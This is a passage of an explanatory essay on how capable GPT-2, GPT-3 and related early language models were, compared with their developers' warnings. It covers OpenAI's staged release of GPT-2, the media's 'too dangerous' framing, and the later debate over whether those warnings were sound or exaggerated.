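# How close early large language models came to the capabilities their developers warned about

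## The models and how their abilities were tested

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces words that could plausibly follow it. In February 2019 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 and held back the full version because it feared misuse. Similar warnings accompanied its successor GPT-3, about a hundred times larger, in 2020. By the end of 2022 the GPT-3.5 series had reached the general public through the chatbot ChatGPT. People still disagree about how close these early models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, came to the abilities their developers warned about. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what counts as "close", and they also mix up two different warnings: that people would soon misuse the models, for spam or disinformation say, and that later AI systems might surpass people.

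### Predicting the next word

Take the unfinished sentence "She filled the kettle to make a cup of". A language model gives every possible next word a probability: perhaps 80% for "tea", 12% for "coffee" and almost nothing for "cement" (the figures are invented). A program picks one word, adds it to the sentence and runs the model again on the longer text. A news story of a page comes out of several hundred such steps. In the notation of Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, the probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each one conditional on everything before it:

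p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The models process text as tokens, which are mostly words but sometimes fragments of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the example of "preposterous", which might split into "prepo", "ster" and "ous".

The probabilities come from a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations. The adjustable numbers in those operations are the model's parameters, and their count is the usual measure of its size. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in real text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion.

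Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages, chosen because users of the forum Reddit had shared links to them that other users approved of. They didn't train it specifically to translate or summarise, but text of this kind contains examples of such tasks. Some pages quote a French sentence and then give the English, so a model that predicts those pages well has to pick up some translation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, the model described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, on 300 billion tokens. A filtered archive of the web made up 60% of the mix, and the rest came from a larger version of the Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia.

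The program that picks the next word usually draws at random according to the probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely word. The kettle sentence would therefore end in "coffee" about one time in eight, and the rest of the text would depend on the word drawn. This process, called sampling, is why the same request gives different outputs on different tries. A "temperature" setting controls how often the program picks unlikely words, and other methods draw only from the few most likely ones.

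### Getting a model to do what the user wants

A model with no further training continues text, sometimes in the wrong direction. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first sentence of a news article, it often continued the sentence as if it were a tweet, adding made-up replies. They fixed this by putting three complete news articles before the new headline. This is called few-shot prompting, in which the user includes worked examples in the text given to the model without changing its parameters. The GPT-3 tests typically used 10 to 100 examples. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction without examples. The difference in results can be very large. On a puzzle that required removing stray punctuation from a word, GPT-3 got 8% right with an instruction alone and about 67% with examples.

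Fine-tuning changes a finished model's parameters by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which is a GPT model fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of public Python code.

Fine-tuning on human judgements made the models easy for ordinary people to use. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to some of about 13,000 requests, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on such answers. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same request, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning (training by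 trial and reward) to adjust the language model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons at the same size. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. The 85% fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given good few-shot prompts, so a careful user could already have obtained part of the improvement through prompting.

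The GPT-3.5 models of 2022 came from applying this kind of training to a newer base model that had learned from both text and code. Chang and Bergen note that text-davinci-002 had learned only from example answers, while text-davinci-003 had also gone through reinforcement learning.

### The early models

| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | February, May, August and November 2019 | OpenAI | 124 million, 355 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion | Anyone, by download, as each size came out |
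| GPT-3 | June 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Approved applicants, through OpenAI's servers |
| Codex | July 2021 | OpenAI | Up to 12 billion | Users of GitHub Copilot and of OpenAI's servers, in later versions |
| Gopher | Trained by December 2020, published December 2021 | DeepMind | 280 billion | DeepMind researchers |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | Google | Up to 137 billion | No public release at the time |
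| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | 540 billion | No public release at the time |
| GPT-3.5 series | 2022 | OpenAI | Not disclosed | OpenAI's customers; the public from November 2022, through ChatGPT |

Published sources use two sets of parameter counts for the same GPT-2 models. The technical paper lists the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, while OpenAI's August 2019 follow-up uses the figures in the table. OpenAI staggered the releases over nine months so that it could watch for misuse between them.

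Access to a model determined who could check its developer's account. Anyone could run GPT-2 once it was released. OpenAI (2020) kept GPT-3 on its own machines and let approved customers use it for approved purposes, partly so that it could cut off abusers. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) includes a data sheet, called a model card, that dates Gopher a full year before the paper's publication and limits its use to DeepMind's own researchers. PaLM, the largest of the group, is known mainly from what Google published, beginning with the announcement *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022). OpenAI set January 2024 as the date for withdrawing the original GPT-3 models and the text-davinci series from its service, so most of the evidence on them comes from tests people ran before then.

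### Benchmarks, ratings and demonstrations

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a program can mark. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models, and most published scores for the early models come from them. They often measure something narrower than their names suggest. Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks, all of them multiple choice except those that were pure text prediction. For the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers computed the probability Gopher gave to each option and counted the highest as its answer, so Gopher didn't write anything. A good score on such tasks is evidence that a model has absorbed the relevant knowledge, but weak evidence that it could write two sound pages on the subject. Rae and colleagues state that they did not focus on long passages.

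A model's training text may also have included the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They then scored the model again on only the questions that shared no run of 13 words with the training text. This check flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. They marked two results as doubtful and left out several others. Leaked answers therefore probably inflated a few of GPT-3's scores but had little effect on most.

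A harder problem is that benchmarks resemble exams more than actual use. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI and found that about 46% asked for open-ended writing and 11% for brainstorming. Classification, which benchmarks test heavily because it's easy to score, made up under 4%. Their raters clearly preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on large collections of public benchmark tasks.

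People can rate free writing directly, but their ratings depend on what they are asked. In *LaMDA*, Google's paper on its conversation model, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) cite a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, a higher share than for some large dialogue models. The researchers therefore also asked raters whether each reply was specific and whether it was interesting.

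How outputs are selected before raters see them matters just as much. To test whether people could tell GPT-3's news articles from real ones, Brown and colleagues had a program select the outputs, so that nobody could pick the good ones. In a Cornell study of GPT-2, a person generated the articles and chose which ones readers would rate, in imitation of a real disinformation team, as OpenAI explained in a footnote. Both designs are legitimate, but their percentages aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-3 design measures the model by itself and the Cornell design measures a model together with an operator who discards the failures.

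Developers and users also published outputs as demonstrations, which shaped public opinion more than tables of scores did. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, included striking samples and a footnote in which the company admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking", since its staff had chosen them by hand. The post also reports that a good sample took a few tries, and that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. A demonstration shows that a model can produce output of that quality, but not how often, unless the developer also reports the number of tries. Similarly, a failure that a critic posts shows that the model can fail in that way, but not how often it does.

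### Capability and reliability

Assessing these models requires distinguishing capability, meaning what a model can do when used in some realistic way, from reliability, the share of attempts that give a usable result. The clearest figures come from programming, where a computer can run the code and check whether it works. Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small programming problems with automatic tests. For three of them, they report Codex's chance of success on a single try as 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. If p is that chance, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives the following results.

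| Chance on one try | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 17% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Someone who tried the middle problem once would most likely report that Codex couldn't solve it, while ten tries would most likely show that it could. Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one try each and 70.2% with a hundred.

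Generating a hundred programs helps only if there is a way to find one that works. Codex-S, a further-tuned version of Codex, solved 37.7% of the problems with one try and 77.5% when automatic tests picked a working program from a hundred attempts. When the researchers instead chose the output to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, a gain about a sixth as large. Test suites can check code, but there is no such test for a persuasive article or a piece of legal advice, so a person has to read the outputs, which takes time and money.

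Unattended work is even harder because each step adds another chance of error. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

### What "close" can mean

The question is how far the early models fell short of each ability that developers warned about, when people used them in the way the developers had in mind. "How far" can mean at least three things here.

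A model's ability can be judged by the quality of the best output a user can get from it with reasonable effort, or by how reliably it works without human help. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics. At that rate, a thousand requests would give some five hundred usable texts, but somebody would have to read all thousand to find them. Quality is the better measure for warnings about misuse by a skilled person with time to spare, while reliability matters more for warnings about automation at scale, such as mass-produced propaganda.

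The last way to measure closeness is the number of years until the ability arrived. This matters most for the long-term warnings, since nobody at OpenAI suggested that GPT-2 itself surpassed people. Unlike the other measures, it can't be determined at the time by testing an early model. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 programming problems in the tests by Chen and colleagues, so by quality or reliability it was far from being a useful programmer in 2020. About a year later Codex, a much smaller model from the same family with further training on code, solved more than a quarter of them on the first attempt.

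## What developers said about their models

Judging how close the early models came to the warnings requires the exact wording of the warnings. Most of the warnings that people still argue about came from OpenAI. Its staff made four kinds of statement, often in a single post: they described what GPT-2 or GPT-3 could already do, described harm that people might do with such models, predicted what later models would be able to do, and argued that AI laboratories should publish their work differently. The February 2019 announcement of GPT-2 contains all four.

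| Kind of statement | Example from the announcement | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Present ability | GPT-2's samples feel close to human quality and hold together for a page or more | The model's outputs at the time |
| Possible misuse | People could use systems like GPT-2 to automate spam | Attempts at misuse, and what they achieved |
| Forecast | Performance should rise with more computing power and data | Later models |
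| Argument for new publication norms | AI researchers will eventually have to decide which work is safe to publish | Experience with later, riskier models |

A laboratory can sensibly rehearse caution on a model that turns out to be harmless, so an argument for new publication norms doesn't depend on GPT-2 being harmful.

### The announcement of GPT-2

OpenAI made strong claims about what GPT-2 could already do and published much of the evidence against them in the same post. It reported record scores on several language benchmarks and gave human scores for some of them. On Winograd schemas, which require working out what a pronoun refers to, GPT-2 scored 70.7% and people scored more than 92%. On LAMBADA, which involves guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 63% and people scored more than 95%. On a test of filling in common nouns missing from children's books, the gap was under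 three points. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 was well behind the best specialised systems in summarisation, translation and question answering.

Staff had also seen the model repeat itself, change the subject for no reason and describe fires burning under water. About half its samples on familiar topics were reasonable, but it could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. Its best-known sample, a news story about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, describes the animals as "four-horned". In the Independent article *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, Cockburn (2019) wrote that the story had reportedly taken ten attempts.

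The post's warnings about misuse were more tentative. OpenAI wrote "We can also imagine" before listing four ways people might misuse such models: to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or faked posts on social media, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Just before this, it listed four benefits, including writing assistants and better speech recognition. The closest thing to a test of misuse was a version of GPT-2 that staff had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews to write reviews with a requested star rating and product category.

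OpenAI's main concern was cost. Its staff argued that GPT-2, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, showed that fake content and disinformation campaigns were becoming cheaper to produce. In June 2019, OpenAI's policy director made a similar point to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describing fake media as increasingly cheap and easy to create (Clark, 2019). The argument required only that GPT-2 could produce passable text with little human work, not that it wrote better propaganda than a person.

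The forecasts were mostly about models later than GPT-2. OpenAI hypothesized that more computing power and data would improve performance, and expected its safety concerns to grow over time. Jack Clark, the policy director, gave journalists rough dates. Datanami (2019) quotes him as telling MIT Technology Review that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda if it matured, and he gave it "one or two years" to do so. The Week's *What makes OpenAI’s text robot ‘malicious’?* quotes a milder remark, that OpenAI was "not sounding the alarm", though two or three more years of progress might change that. Together, the remarks place the danger somewhere between early 2020 and early 2022.

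OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 and withheld the larger ones, the training code and the training text. It called this an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". Its reasons were largely about publication. Biologists and computer security researchers had long debated what was safe to publish, and OpenAI thought that AI researchers would have to do the same. It acknowledged that other groups had the skill to rebuild GPT-2, but thought that withholding the model would reduce the number who did so at first and leave more time for discussion. The post ended by asking governments to do more to track the progress and spread of AI.

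### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

OpenAI's announcement said it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". This is its nearest wording to "too dangerous to release", a phrase that doesn't appear in the announcement and emerged in headlines over the next few days.

On the day of the announcement, the headline of MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) still presented misuse as a risk. Wired's headline was "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", which is preserved as a link in Futurism's *Amazing New AI Churns Out Coherent Paragraphs of Text*. A day later, in the headline and first sentence of the Independent's story, Cockburn attributed to OpenAI the judgement that the model was too dangerous to release. The article quotes OpenAI's post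 at length, but that judgement does not appear in any of the quotations. TechCrunch ran a headline in almost the same words on 17 February, which Bailey listed on a digital scholarship blog in *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It’s Considered too Dangerous*.

The following week, Slate collected three more headlines. Metro's described an AI so powerful that it "Must Be Kept Locked Up for the Good of Humanity". CNET's attributed to OpenAI the words "Our Text Generator Is So Good It's Scary", and a Guardian column was titled "AI Can Write Just Like Me. Brace for the Robot Apocalypse". Slate remarked that someone who had read only the headlines might have thought OpenAI had built a weapons-grade chatbot.

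By November, news reports routinely attributed the "too dangerous" description to OpenAI. The Verge reported the full release under a headline about the AI that OpenAI "Said Was Too Dangerous To Share", and Slashdot relayed the story as *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous*. The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) the same week.

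Most of these headlines turned a statement about possible misuse into one about present ability. OpenAI had written that people might do harm with systems *like* GPT-2. The headlines described GPT-2 itself as too good or too powerful for anyone to have safely. They left out OpenAI's doubts about its decision, and also the argument about publication norms, without which the decision makes little sense. The articles themselves were often better. Cockburn included the admission that getting a good sample took a few tries, and Slate interviewed researchers about whether withholding a model achieves anything.

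OpenAI's staff also added to the confusion by sometimes making stronger claims to journalists than they had made in the post. beSpacific's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* reproduces Clark's comment to MIT Technology Review that early tests had quickly shown "it's possible to generate malicious-esque content quite easily", a claim about what GPT-2 could already do. According to Futurism, David Luan, OpenAI's vice president of engineering, told Wired that someone with malicious intent could generate "high quality fake news". Headlines based on these interviews were better supported than those based on the post.

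OpenAI's press briefing added to the confusion. According to The Next Web, OpenAI emailed selected journalists under embargo before the announcement. About half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, so reporters could easily merge the two stories. OpenAI's representatives later said that they weren't certain GPT-2 was safe but hadn't known it to be dangerous, and that their concern was about text generators in general. Those clarifications came after the headlines and reached far fewer people.

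### Why OpenAI held the model back

The public statements don't make clear how much the decision was due to GPT-2's abilities and how much to the wish for new norms. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share risky work, gives the fullest inside account. It draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, including several with OpenAI staff who appear under pseudonyms.

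The idea of withholding research predated the model. In an early 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, academics and OpenAI staff asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. One author told Shevlane that talking about publication norms was easy and that somebody had to act.

A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that staff experimented with GPT-2 during 2018 and asked one another whether they should worry about "deep fakes for text". The samples alarmed many of them, and most were unsure what to think. Some urged him not to release the model before the US midterm elections that November. Another interviewee also mentioned politics, particularly the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

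The alarm grew as training continued and the outputs improved. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He posted samples to colleagues and told them how many tries each had taken, which counts in OpenAI's favour because it suggests that the alarm didn't come from hand-picked samples alone. But the staff were comparing GPT-2 with earlier, weaker language programs, and Cameron thought it was a "very significant qualitative advance" over those. An advance that large could startle the staff even if GPT-2 wasn't good enough to run a disinformation campaign.

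Cameron also acknowledged a symbolic motive. OpenAI wanted to break with the default of publishing everything, which he expected to be unpopular. He reasoned that if laboratories didn't start changing their habits while the idea still seemed "like a big joke", they wouldn't be ready when it mattered, perhaps five years later. A member of the policy team, called Robin in the dissertation, agreed that there was "some symbolism" in the decision.

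The final motive was competition over how the public would first hear about such models. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post on Transformer-XL, a related design, and mentioned realistic long articles as an exciting application. Cameron and his colleagues assumed that Google wouldn't take special care in releasing its model or draw attention to the risks, so they decided to speak publicly first and frame the subject themselves.

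These are recollections, and at least some date from 2020 or later, when the announcement was already famous, so staff may have remembered more foresight than they had. But there is evidence from the time for the symbolic motive. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Clark explained that the field would need many historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some because none existed. If this was a large part of the reason for withholding GPT-2, the decision is weak evidence of how capable its developers thought the model was. Shevlane adds that a laboratory can hardly describe its model as a new risk without also seeming to claim a breakthrough, which helps explain why many researchers dismissed the announcement as hype.

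### Nine months of staged release

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it updated the original post with a plan to release the larger versions one at a time.

| Date in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Concern about misuse of the larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Much lower risk than the full model; many others could already train something similar |
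| August | 774 million | Research with partners on misuse and benefits; more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Little gain in credibility over the previous version; no strong evidence of misuse; completing the test of staged release |

The lower parameter counts in the early posts were a mistake, as OpenAI later acknowledged.

Between these dates OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the versions it hadn't yet published. It signed agreements with four institutions, which studied how readers responded to GPT-2's articles, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had and how to detect its output. OpenAI's August follow-up, *GPT-2*, said that Cornell researchers' findings on readers' willingness to believe the model's articles had made staff more cautious about releasing language models in general. Its November post, *GPT-2*, cited further results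 from the same researchers as a reason to release the full model, because readers found it only slightly more credible than the version anyone could already download.

The two conclusions are compatible because one is about how convincing GPT-2's text was and the other is about how much difference one more release would make. OpenAI was therefore not withdrawing its earlier claims about the quality of the text when it published the full model.

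OpenAI revised its view of the danger from unsophisticated users. Its report on the nine-month staged release of GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), divided potential abusers into three tiers. The lowest tier was people with little skill or money, some of them merely curious. The middle tier could program well enough to build a spam tool, and the top tier was well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for governments. After monitoring online forums, the researchers concluded that threats from the lower tiers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They could say much less about the top tier, because such groups don't discuss their plans in public.

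Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still hard to make a model produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them, which remained an obstacle to misuse. They also argued against continuing to withhold the full model, since motivated people could repeat the work now that OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smaller versions.

The campaign for new publication norms had mixed results. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released their fake-news generator, Grover, in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. One of them, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review that withholding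 GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

### GPT-3: better text, calmer warnings

OpenAI's researchers claimed more for GPT-3 than for GPT-2 but expressed less alarm about its immediate effects. In the 2020 GPT-3 paper, they wrote that people had difficulty telling several paragraphs of its text from human writing, which they called a "concerning milestone". They also listed more possible misuses than they had for GPT-2, adding fraudulent student essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexting, in which a swindler invents a story to win a victim's trust.

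The developers judged that the threat from people with low or moderate skill was not immediate. They had found no successful use of language models by such people since GPT-2, and talk of misuse had risen and fallen with media coverage. For the most capable groups, they consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in those groups' operations. The analysts explained that nobody had convincingly shown language models to be much better than existing ways of producing text, and that methods for controlling what the models wrote were at a very early stage.

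The researchers said that "significant improvements in reliability" would change their minds. They gave the example of a disinformation bot whose posts make sense 99% of the time. It would save a lot of labour, but somebody would still have to read every post to catch the other 1%, which limits the size of the operation. They expected that AI researchers would eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users more. This warning is more precise than the one from 2019 because the researchers identified the missing ability.

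"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, also acknowledged the model's weaknesses. Long passages sometimes lost coherence, contradicted themselves or included sentences that didn't follow. The model had trouble with questions about everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. It did little better than guessing on some tests that compared two sentences or two uses of a word.

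From June 2020, approved customers could use GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which let their programs exchange text with OpenAI's servers. OpenAI gave three reasons for not offering the model as a download. Selling access would pay for research. Few organisations could run models that large, so a hosted service would make them available to smaller businesses. OpenAI could also cut off anyone who misused the model, which it could not do once people had their own copies.

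The safety argument was already in OpenAI's original announcement, before the company revised that page in September 2020. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quotes the argument from that announcement, including the judgement that an API "feels inherently safer". Still, OpenAI listed the commercial reason first, and the press noticed the change in approach. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opens by contrasting OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold a text generator with its new plan to sell one.

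When asked how offering GPT-3 through an API fitted with its earlier warnings, OpenAI said that it would have been difficult to prevent misuse of GPT-2 after an open release, whereas the API let it review each application before launch. Reviewers were to be most wary of products that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject, and to prefer those that kept a person in the loop. By this account, GPT-3 was potentially more harmful than GPT-2, but controlled access made it acceptable to offer.

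In July 2020, as the first users posted their experiments with GPT-3, the public began making stronger claims about the model than its developer did. Mind Matters (2020) describes excited suggestions that GPT-3 threatened whole industries or showed signs of self-awareness, and quotes an Independent headline of 20 July about a tool that could design websites and prescribe medicine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already tried to lower expectations. "The GPT-3 hype is way too much," he wrote, in a remark also quoted in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. He thanked people for their compliments but pointed to "serious weaknesses" and "very silly mistakes". He thought AI was going to change the world and that GPT-3 was only an early glimpse of that.

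Altman's comment combines a low estimate of present ability with a very high forecast. Quoting only half of it can make him look like either a sceptic about language models or a promoter of them.

### The charter and artificial general intelligence

OpenAI discussed AI that surpasses people in a separate set of documents. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits everyone. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ability to write a convincing page of news falls far short of that definition.

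OpenAI's charter gives no date for AGI and describes the timeline as uncertain. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI arrived, so warnings about much weaker systems would be consistent with the charter.

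Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026) reports that the new principles Altman published in April 2026 dropped that commitment and mention AGI twice, compared with twelve times in the charter.

In the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI quoted its charter only once, for the expectation that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. It did not present GPT-2 as close to AGI. In August 2019, Clark connected the two by saying that laboratories would need experience of careful release before they had anything like AGI to release. All four misuses in the announcement require a person with bad intentions, whereas the long-term worry includes systems that act against their makers' wishes.

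OpenAI's mission was well known. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summarised the company's charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people. Less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a new company to raise more capital, and two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, explained the move in *The OpenAI Mission* as part of the attempt to build safe AGI. Readers who saw both announcements within a few weeks could easily mistake a warning about spam and fake news for one about superhuman machines. The Guardian's joke about a robot apocalypse and Metro's appeal to the good of humanity both concerned superhuman machines, but OpenAI had made no claim about GPT-2 on that subject.

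## Three readings of the warnings

People began arguing about OpenAI's warnings on the day it announced GPT-2, and three positions have lasted. Some people think the warnings were early but sound, because the misuses were coming and laboratories needed to practise caution before it mattered. Others think OpenAI exaggerated or misdirected them, because GPT-2 was an ordinary advance that other groups could copy, or because the real harms of language models lay elsewhere. A smaller group thinks the warnings understated what was coming, and that the people who mocked them understated it even more. Someone can hold parts of all three positions, for example by believing that GPT-2 was nearly harmless, that OpenAI's publicity served its own interests and that the public was unprepared for later models.

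### Early but sound

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, argued in detail for withholding the full GPT-2 model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried about fake news, but more about astroturfing, which means faking popular support for a cause. Someone had already done this on a large scale to support the US Federal Communications Commission's decision to end net neutrality, but the fake comments were recognizable because they all followed almost the same format. Varying the wording by hand takes time and money. Zelikman expected GPT-2 to remove this obstacle by producing any number of short, varied comments on any article.

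This argument requires little of GPT-2. A two-sentence comment has little room to contradict itself, so it hardly matters that the model often lost coherence over a page. Zelikman conceded that its longer texts had problems with consistency, but added that fake news had never needed to be consistent.

He also argued that researchers should work out their rules on a case with limited consequences before they faced a harder one. He called GPT-2 "a good toy example, with real implications". He expected a copy to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, so his argument didn't depend on keeping the model from people determined to abuse it. He hoped the decision would start a debate and give lawmakers a chance to respond.

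Another argument for waiting is that a laboratory can reverse it. OpenAI could later publish a model it had withheld, but it couldn't recall copies that people had downloaded. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, drew a comparison with computer security in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). People who find a software flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details. Otherwise, attackers can exploit the flaw before anyone has a defence, which is called a zero-day attack. Howard was reluctant to make zero-day threats normal in AI.

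Howard was undecided about the release because waiting also has drawbacks. He expected the most serious abuser to be a foreign power trying to influence an election. Such a power could easily afford to train its own model, while small organisations that might study GPT-2 or build defences against it could not. Withholding the model would therefore mostly restrain people who posed little danger. Zelikman acknowledged the same problem and quoted Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who supported the decision but was sad that tinkerers could no longer build applications and start-ups on GPT-2.

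### Jack Clark's second thoughts

Five years later, Clark (2024), OpenAI's former policy director, who had since moved to its rival Anthropic, reviewed the episode in his newsletter (*Import AI 375*). He asked whether the misuses on OpenAI's list had happened and answered "Absolutely", but with large qualifications. They had mostly happened with much better models that came out far later, and they had been further away and, as of 2024, less significant than OpenAI thought. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been the mass production of low-grade content to make money online. OpenAI's list had not included this, because the people doing it mean no particular harm.

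Clark said OpenAI erred partly because its staff had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do with GPT-2, when very few groups have that much skill and money. Large-scale misuse became possible only with simple interfaces such as ChatGPT, which anyone could use.

Clark also regretted how OpenAI presented its case. It had compared synthetic news articles with real ones, but had done no experiment to support its warning about impersonation, so outsiders had little reason to trust that part. He suspected that withholding the model had provoked people into building and publishing more copies than they would have after a normal release. OpenAI could not have kept control for long anyway, because training such a model soon became much cheaper. Clark cited a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and put the cost in 2024 at about $250.

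He still defended the 2019 post's recommendation that governments monitor the abilities and spread of AI systems. But he had become wary of policies, such as licences for AI developers, that are built on a single forecast. He thought that people who correctly foresee a misuse are still poor at predicting when it will come, how widespread it will be and how much damage it will do.

Clark's retrospective supports the early-but-sound reading less than his "Absolutely" suggests. Fake news, impersonation and spam all existed before GPT-2, so it was fairly easy to predict that people would eventually use language models for them. Predicting when was harder. In 2019 Clark told journalists that the technology might be ready for disinformation in one or two years, and his later account implies that this was too soon. That mistake defeats the case for treating GPT-2 itself as dangerous, but the argument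 for rehearsing caution still holds, since a rehearsal has to come early.

### The charge of exaggeration

Many language-processing researchers responded to the announcement with irritation or jokes, some of which The Next Web collected. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human might spread fake news. Matt Gardner, another researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model before the announcement but no researcher he knew of had.

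Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, set out the argument behind the jokes in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He called GPT-2 good work of a kind that any of tens of equally strong laboratories might produce in a month or two. OpenAI seemed to assume its technology was special, and if it wasn't, Lipton couldn't see what withholding it would achieve. He also called the technology "unremarkable" in a tweet that IEEE Spectrum later quoted.

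Lipton had taken the danger seriously since 2015, when he trained networks to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He thought OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried, but he objected to their habit of promoting immature work on the company's blog, often by playing up its bearing on human safety. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI had expected others to copy GPT-2 and only wanted to gain time for discussion, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

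Whether GPT-2 was an ordinary advance depends partly on which test is used. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which falls as a model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the best earlier score was 18.3 and GPT-2's was 17.48. Shevlane quotes a researcher's sarcastic tweet that an improvement of 0.8 must have made the model dangerous.

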